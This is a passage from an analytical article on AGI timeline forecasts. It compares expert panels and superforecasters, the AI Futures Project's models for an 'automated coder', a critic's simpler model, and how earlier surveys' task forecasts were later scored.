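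A footnote in the same article describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority of tasks" allows for a few occupations AI can't do. Panelists who had this version in mind were forecasting a somewhat different event.

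A majority of panelists decides the outcome, so nobody has to run a test, which avoids the trouble Metaculus has with SAT papers and model Ferraris. But panelists then have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as AI's abilities. Experts already disagree about whether AGI exists, and a majority might not agree that a system meets the definition until years after it first did. The panel may also no longer exist in 2050.

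The panel's date is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts date of 2042 for HLMI. Machines that could do every task more cheaply than people would meet most of the panel's definition, so the panel's AGI should arrive at about the same time or earlier. Commercial release, a slow majority and the 90th-percentile standard might add a few years, but probably not fifteen. The rest of the gap could be real disagreement between the two groups, or it could come from the wording, because the panel's definition mentions occupations and AI Impacts got 2098 when it asked about occupations.

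### Taking away the condition

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by the 80% gives the overall chance of agreement by that year.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
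| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the median answers imply that AGI will probably not exist in 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that in 2057 or 2058.

The overall median date depends heavily on the 80% chance of AGI this century. With the same conditional curve, someone who put that chance at 95% would have an overall median of about 2052, and someone who put it at 60% would have one of about 2077. Someone who put it below 50% would have no median date this century, but would still answer "2050" to the second question.

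Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%. If their curve is about as wide as the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

This calculation combines two medians as though they came from one person, but the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. If experts who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner, the two rankings are similar and 40% is about right. That seems likely, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

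The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates how uncertain the experts are as a group, because it reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half of the total variation. For example, when experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, a typical expert's middle range ran from 9% to 28%. The middle range of all the experts' forecasts combined into one distribution ran from 7% to 35%, about 1.4 times as wide. If the same ratio held for the AGI forecasts, the middle half of the combined distribution would cover about 37 years instead of 26.

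### The 2022 tournament

The institute had compared experts and superforecasters before, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They worked in teams and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would make the groups' forecasts converge. The forecasts did not converge, and Hadshar reports that they differed most on AI.

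One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on how likely AGI is this century, but experts thought it was more than twice as likely by 2050 as superforecasters did. The tournament included a question nearly identical to Metaculus's question about general AI. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would arrive before 2035, and experts gave a 5% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Five AI specialists are far too few to represent the field, and the larger group of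 experts was also small.

According to one team's written summary, members who expected AGI early were extrapolating from the language models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it late were thinking of the field's 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

A follow-up survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, gives reason to be careful with all such numbers. It asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, without mentioning transformative AI.

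| Median answer | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only | 15% | 5% |

All three medians fall, even though allowing thirty more years can't make an event less likely. If everyone had been consistent, the medians wouldn't have fallen, so some people must have contradicted themselves. The words "transformative AI" apparently affected answers more than the extra thirty years did, even among people with outstanding forecasting records.

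### Who did better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists four AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and MMLU. The fourth is AI systems' gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

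| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Gizmodo's news article *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts had forecast the Olympiad gold for 2030 and superforecasters for 2035. The experts were about five years too late and the superforecasters about ten.

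The experts clearly did better on these questions. Dividing their probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios from about 2.2 to 3.7, with a product of about 65. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four outcomes were independent, but they are closely related, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. A forecaster who failed to expect that improvement in 2022 would have got all four wrong. Together, the four results are therefore probably closer to a single result with a ratio of three to one, which is weak evidence.

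Both groups were wrong in the opposite direction about climate technology.

| In 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't justify moving every technology forecast earlier.

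The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well over all 38 questions, and that both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. Neither group beat either of two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules suited the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

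The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust. So far this hasn't worked, because the most accurate forecasters held much the same range of views about catastrophic risks by 2100 as the least accurate. That result concerns risk, not the date of AGI, but it weakens the argument that the experts' earlier AGI dates deserve more trust because they better forecast scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

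Experts and superforecasters may disagree less about what a given AI advance would imply than about whether it will happen. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress if AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The median was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI winning on day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

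### The panel's own short-range forecasts

The panel that began in 2025 has kept underestimating results on AI tests. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

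The result is less impressive than it looks, because that set had only 15 problems. One reader of the article noted that the leading models had each solved one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but a more plausible one for the best score among many models. The forecast was still too low, because the question is about the highest score, and the institute says the question will settle at 33% or more.

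In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the harder fourth tier saturated, so that forecast was almost certainly too low as well.

In the spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with an 80% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

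| | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

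The experts' two answers are also an odd combination. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter more doublings, but the experts allowed three or four years for them. They seem to have expected progress to slow almost immediately to about a quarter of its earlier pace. Some may have had a reason, such as a shortage of money or computing power, but people also tend to pick round, distant years when asked for a date. The superforecasters also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one.

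### Whether the surprises have changed the dates

The spring 2026 survey was the first in which the panel gave dates for AGI, so there is no earlier date to compare with 2050. The best evidence of a change of mind comes from another question, which the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and repeated nine months later. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

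| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times, so newcomers can't have caused the rise. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. By then the experts had underestimated AI test results at least twice, but they raised their forecast of AI's importance by only a fifth of a level on average.

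An expert can reasonably be surprised by how fast AI improves at programming puzzles and still think it is decades away from doing the hardest office jobs. Gizmodo quotes a panelist who expects AI to run into thousands of bottlenecks that will become visible only as other work speeds up. On this view, a high score on LiveCodeBench Pro is weak evidence about how soon AI can beat the best professionals in every non-physical occupation.

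Level 9 also includes the Industrial Revolution, so the question is almost a direct one about transformative AI. In the spring of 2026, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply an overall chance of only a little over 20% that it will arrive by then. The gap may arise partly because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. But many panelists apparently think that AI could change society as much as industrialisation did without first outperforming professionals in every office job.

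Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Their average on Silver's scale rose by about twice as much. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and in 2026 their answers implied a 40% chance that the panel would agree on AGI by 2047. The experts' figure for 2050 was 45.5% in 2022 and 40% in 2026. These are different people forecasting different events, so the small fall among experts isn't meaningful, but the large gap between the groups has disappeared. In the panel's first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts on most questions where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

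Superforecasters had more to correct because they had been further off about the mathematics tests and the Olympiad. Changing their view was a reasonable response to those errors, but it doesn't show that 2047 is right. The tournament's next AGI result is due in 2030. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the AI experts, who gave this a 9% chance, will score better than the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, but both groups will have been badly wrong.

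## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from trends and models

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a computer model rather than a poll. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each estimate how fast AI is improving and how good it has to become, and the model turns their estimates into dates. Anyone who disagrees with an estimate can change it on the project's website and get a different date.

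Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later.

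### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's main forecast is for the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this will happen by mid-2028, and Lifland by mid-2030.

The automated coder should come before AGI under most definitions of AGI, because it only has to replace one occupation at one company. The project's own version of AGI has to match the best professionals in nearly every kind of mental work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have plenty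 of data on how they do it.

Even with an automated coder, people would still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the project calls research taste. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the project forecasts coding first because automating AI research could make everything after it arrive much sooner.

A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that no company will ever face the choice in the definition. The reader argued that either option would probably ruin the company until AI is far past the milestone, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland could not settle a dispute about whether AI had reached it. The project conceded the weakness but replied that the alternatives all seemed worse. The forecast therefore lacks resolution criteria like Metaculus's and may be hard to score even after its date has passed.

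### Counting the doublings

The project's original method starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

In March 2026 METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate for Anthropic's Mythos model. If a company could do without programmers once AI can handle projects that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which is about seven doublings. The table also shows the results for longer requirements and for a doubling time of seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025.

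| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 3 work-years | 8.6 | 34 months (January 2029) | 60 months (March 2031) |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 56 months (November 2030) | 98 months (May 2034) |

METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An error in the starting point matters fairly little, since a true horizon of 32 hours would bring the date forward by only one doubling. Nobody can now check whether the horizon is still doubling every four months, which is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more.

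The success rate matters more. Kokotajlo and Lifland set their requirements at 80%, and Mythos manages only about three hours at that rate. A work-year is then 9.3 doublings away, and the four-month pace gives April 2029. (The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a much slower pace.)

The kind of task may matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on programming projects that would take a person years or decades, if the projects need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. At a 90% success rate, the predicted length falls to hours or days. A required horizon of one year is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the success rate.

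### Doublings that get shorter

Lifland thinks it about 90% likely that each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. One reason is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while an AI that can complete a hundred-year project already has most of the skills it needs for a five-hundred-year one.

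If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d(1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

With d at four months and g at 0.9, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and fourteen take 31 instead of 56. The total time can never exceed d / (1 − g), which is 40 months here, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. If g is 0.99, each doubling is also shorter than the last, but the first seven still take 27 months. The argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite applies equally to both values of g.

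Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at METR at the time, asked why it should happen around 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland said the method's two big limitations are the shape of the curve and the fact that people disagree wildly about the required horizon. He chose the shape mainly from his own sense of how hard each jump would be, without checking how that affected the curve's settings. If he is right, AI's success rate should eventually fall off less steeply as tasks get longer, but he said this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

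Under this assumption, the required horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. When Lifland put his own figure into Kokotajlo's version of the model, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the date moved from October 2028 to December 2029, a delay of 14 months. If every doubling had taken 4.5 months, the delay would have been 31 months.

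Their other disagreements matter less. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 only moved the date from June to October 2028. Lifland says Kokotajlo thinks a company could manage with less reliable AI, and that Kokotajlo counts the time for team projects differently. Kokotajlo also argues that once AI can handle fairly long tasks, it might improve fast enough to stay ahead of whatever comes next. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

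### What else goes into the model

Predicting that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace assumes that computing power and research staff will keep growing at their current rates, which Lifland thinks is impossible for more than a few years. The model therefore ties the time horizon to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. Each doubling takes longer if investment slows and less time if AI speeds up research.

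Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a METR finding that internal AI systems are probably helping Anthropic's models improve at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. But this feedback loop may be weaker in AI research as a whole than at one company on tasks with clear goals.

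The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. These adjustments are sensible, but running the model does not reproduce them.

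How soon AGI follows depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires research taste. Chan and colleagues describe a quantity, r, that compares how fast the automated research workforce grows with how fast new discoveries get harder. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates from past AI progress range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else slowed it. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would slow it. The project was more cautious in December 2025. With Lifland's estimates, research taste alone made each successive speed-up come sooner than the last in only 38% of its simulations.

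### Dates from programmers' speed and company revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder. Its favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

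Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The date is sensitive to present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and the lower figure would put the date in April 2030. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

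The estimate of the doubling time also rests on weak data. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong new model, the project calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five out of respect for colleagues who thought it was longer. The project argues that employees' overestimates affect the doubling time only if the bias is growing. But the first figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent rise may come from comparing different groups and kinds of average.

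One reader raised the more basic objection that programmers who work 20 times faster with AI may still be indispensable, because the AI may produce nothing useful without them. The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a curve with a ceiling above 100%, so the share always reaches 100% if AI keeps improving. The project defends this assumption by arguing that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people. That is plausible, but the assumption builds the automated coder's eventual arrival into the model.

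The third method links the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on a broad index of AI capabilities. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in scores, which currently takes about a year. The forecasters assume that revenue will grow more slowly, by a factor of five to seven a year, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had already seen results from the simple uplift model when he chose his. The project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

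### How the dates have moved

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | not given | not given | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | not given | not given | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
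| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The coding dates in the first row are for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone. Most of the AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last two are approximate because the project said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

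The scenario's title misled several newspapers, which reported the January dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but neither had it as his median when they published. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and Lifland's had never been that early.

New data contributed little to the forecasts' move to later dates in December 2025. With Lifland's best estimates, the old model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031.

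| Change to the model | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 year later |

Only about seven months of this change came from slower-than-expected growth in time horizons at an 80% success rate. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model ignored that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. Lifland's published date moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model.

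New data mattered much more in April 2026, after METR published revised measurements and results for several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he assumed the milestone requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because the requirement had been measured.

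The faster trend was probably the main reason both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was then about 1.5 hours, roughly ten doublings short of a work-year. By a rough calculation, shortening each doubling by a month and a half brings the date forward by 15 months, while lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward by about six. Together these exceed the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's date moved, probably because shorter later doublings reduce both effects. Lifland's date moved at least as far, and the project mentions no change to his requirement.

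Forecasters still have to judge whether that trend will last. In December, Kokotajlo suspected that progress since 2024 had been fast because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, one kind of training, and he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The new models showed no slowdown, but they covered only a few months of progress.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. It also included Halstead's first forecast, which gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Since then, all three forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Allowing for laws or voluntary pauses would make them later. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published another update.

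### A simpler model

Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test influential AI forecasting models. Thomas Kwa of METR has done some of this work on the AI Futures Project's model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he objects that the project's model has 33 adjustable parameters and that changing one of them, which controls how quickly the doublings get shorter, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

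Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI does a growing share, f, of AI research and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Research staff then get through their work 1 / (1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI does half the work and 100 times as fast if it does 99%. AI's share never quite reaches 100% in this model, and the model's median date for 99% is 2032.

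That is later than the project's dates for the automated coder, as expected, because AI research includes much more than programming. The result suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on doublings getting shorter. But Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes his inputs as educated guesses. He took some of them from other forecasting models, so his model can't independently confirm that those models have the right inputs.

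The project had already acknowledged the problem with time horizons. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed, and the August update gave it more weight than the other two methods. Uplift is more relevant than time horizons, whose meaning is unclear, but unlike them it isn't measured well.

Other critics accept the trends but not the conclusion. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize disagree mainly about how much can be inferred from benchmark results about progress towards human-level AI. Neither Kwa's model nor a better estimate of the doubling time would settle that disagreement.

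### Grading *AI 2027*

The project also uses the scenario itself as a forecast. It compares real progress with the scenario's predictions, estimates how fast reality is moving by comparison, and stretches the remaining timetable to match. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the project puts its automated coder at the start of 2027. At a pace p, the new date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / p

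In early 2026, the project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it raised this to 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. A pace of 75% implies a date of mid-2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's April forecast. He made the model's date only one month earlier in response.

Some of the scenario's less measurable predictions have fared worse. The project thinks that its early-2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate, but China has not merged its AI companies' work into a national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. AI is also much less prominent in one public opinion survey than the project predicted, although the project now doubts that it chose a good measure.

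The authors grade their own scenario and choose the measures, and in August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation. A more serious weakness is that the scenario's most unusual claims are about 2027, when it predicts AI will start to improve itself very rapidly. Someone who expected steady progress throughout could also have predicted much of what happened by August 2026. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace up to that point is good evidence that the authors understood the trends in coding, but very weak evidence for rapid self-improvement.

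## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but AI Impacts has also asked researchers about smaller tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. In 2016 it asked about 32 tasks, and the median forecast for 20 of them fell within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* presented the near-term tasks as a way to check later how reliable individual experts are.

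### Forecasts of single tasks

AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily tell what a lab could do, so Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023. The table shows nine of the 2016 tasks and one that AI Impacts added in 2023.

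| Task | Median forecast | Outcome | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | |
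| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 | Whisper |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | Codex |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 (disputed) | Agent57 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
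| Improve an open language model by further training, without human help (2023 survey) | by 2028 | by early 2026 | Several coding agents |

Most of the evidence for the completed tasks comes from the developers. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Science* in 2019 that Pluribus had beaten top professionals at six-player poker, although nobody has entered a program in the World Series. OpenAI published a paper on Codex in 2021 and one in 2022 on Whisper, which came close to professional transcribers. It reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave coding agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small open models.

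Some of the failures were near misses. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players in 2019, but it could not reliably beat the best players. Robots have folded laundry in public demonstrations, but the task also requires folding it as fast as a shop employee.

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' median answers implied that about 9 would be done by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. Levermore concludes that they did a fairly good job.

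That conclusion is somewhat generous. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. The researchers knew roughly how many tasks AI would master, but their view of which ones hardly improved their score. They did have some idea which ones, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. Levermore also rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made the researchers look worse than they were.

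The score also depends on a few borderline verdicts. Levermore counted the Atari and essay tasks as not yet done in February 2023. But DeepMind had reported in 2020 that Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, and ChatGPT was already writing decent essays. The rounded forecast for each task was 10%, so changing a verdict to "done" raises that task's squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Changing both raises the overall score to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% for every task. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore declined to rescore the list for GPT-4 because OpenAI had not made the model's abilities public by February, though they seemed to exist by then.

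Researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language. By Levermore's cutoff, the median dates for eight tasks had passed, and AI had done four of them. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. AI had also done six tasks before their median dates, and most of these involved speech, text or code.

The date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on the last task that machines master, so slow progress in robotics could delay it no matter how fast language models improve.

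Forecasts that were too late are also easier to find than forecasts that were too early. AI beat the median forecast for the Putnam by about 25 years, and among respondents asked to name years, the median had given it only a 10% chance by 2031. But a forecast of 2050 can't turn out to be too early until 2050. Anyone who checks only the long-range forecasts that already have an outcome will therefore find that all of them were too late, even if most of the rest turn out to be too early.

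The 2022 and 2023 surveys are harder to score because fewer of their dates have passed, but they show that researchers can misjudge what AI can already do. AI Impacts kept the old tasks on the list even if AI had probably done them. In the summer of 2022, respondents still put several tasks about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them by the end of the year. In 2023, each respondent got four tasks at random, so many respondents were probably forecasting outside their own specialty.

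Grace and colleagues compared newer forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Some of these shifts were unavoidable, since a task still undone after its forecast date needs a later one. But over the same years, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers apparently did not derive their HLMI date from their task forecasts, so accurate task forecasts would be only indirect evidence that the HLMI date is right.

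### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus users have a good forecasting record overall, but a less impressive one on AI. Peter Mühlbacher and Peter Scoblic, who worked for Metaculus, analysed 64 settled yes-or-no questions in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023) and found that the community's Brier score was 0.207. A well-calibrated forecaster who answered either 30% or 70% to every question would expect 0.21, so the community had some useful information, but rarely enough to be confident. An earlier analysis of fewer questions gave a score of 0.237, not much better than a coin toss.

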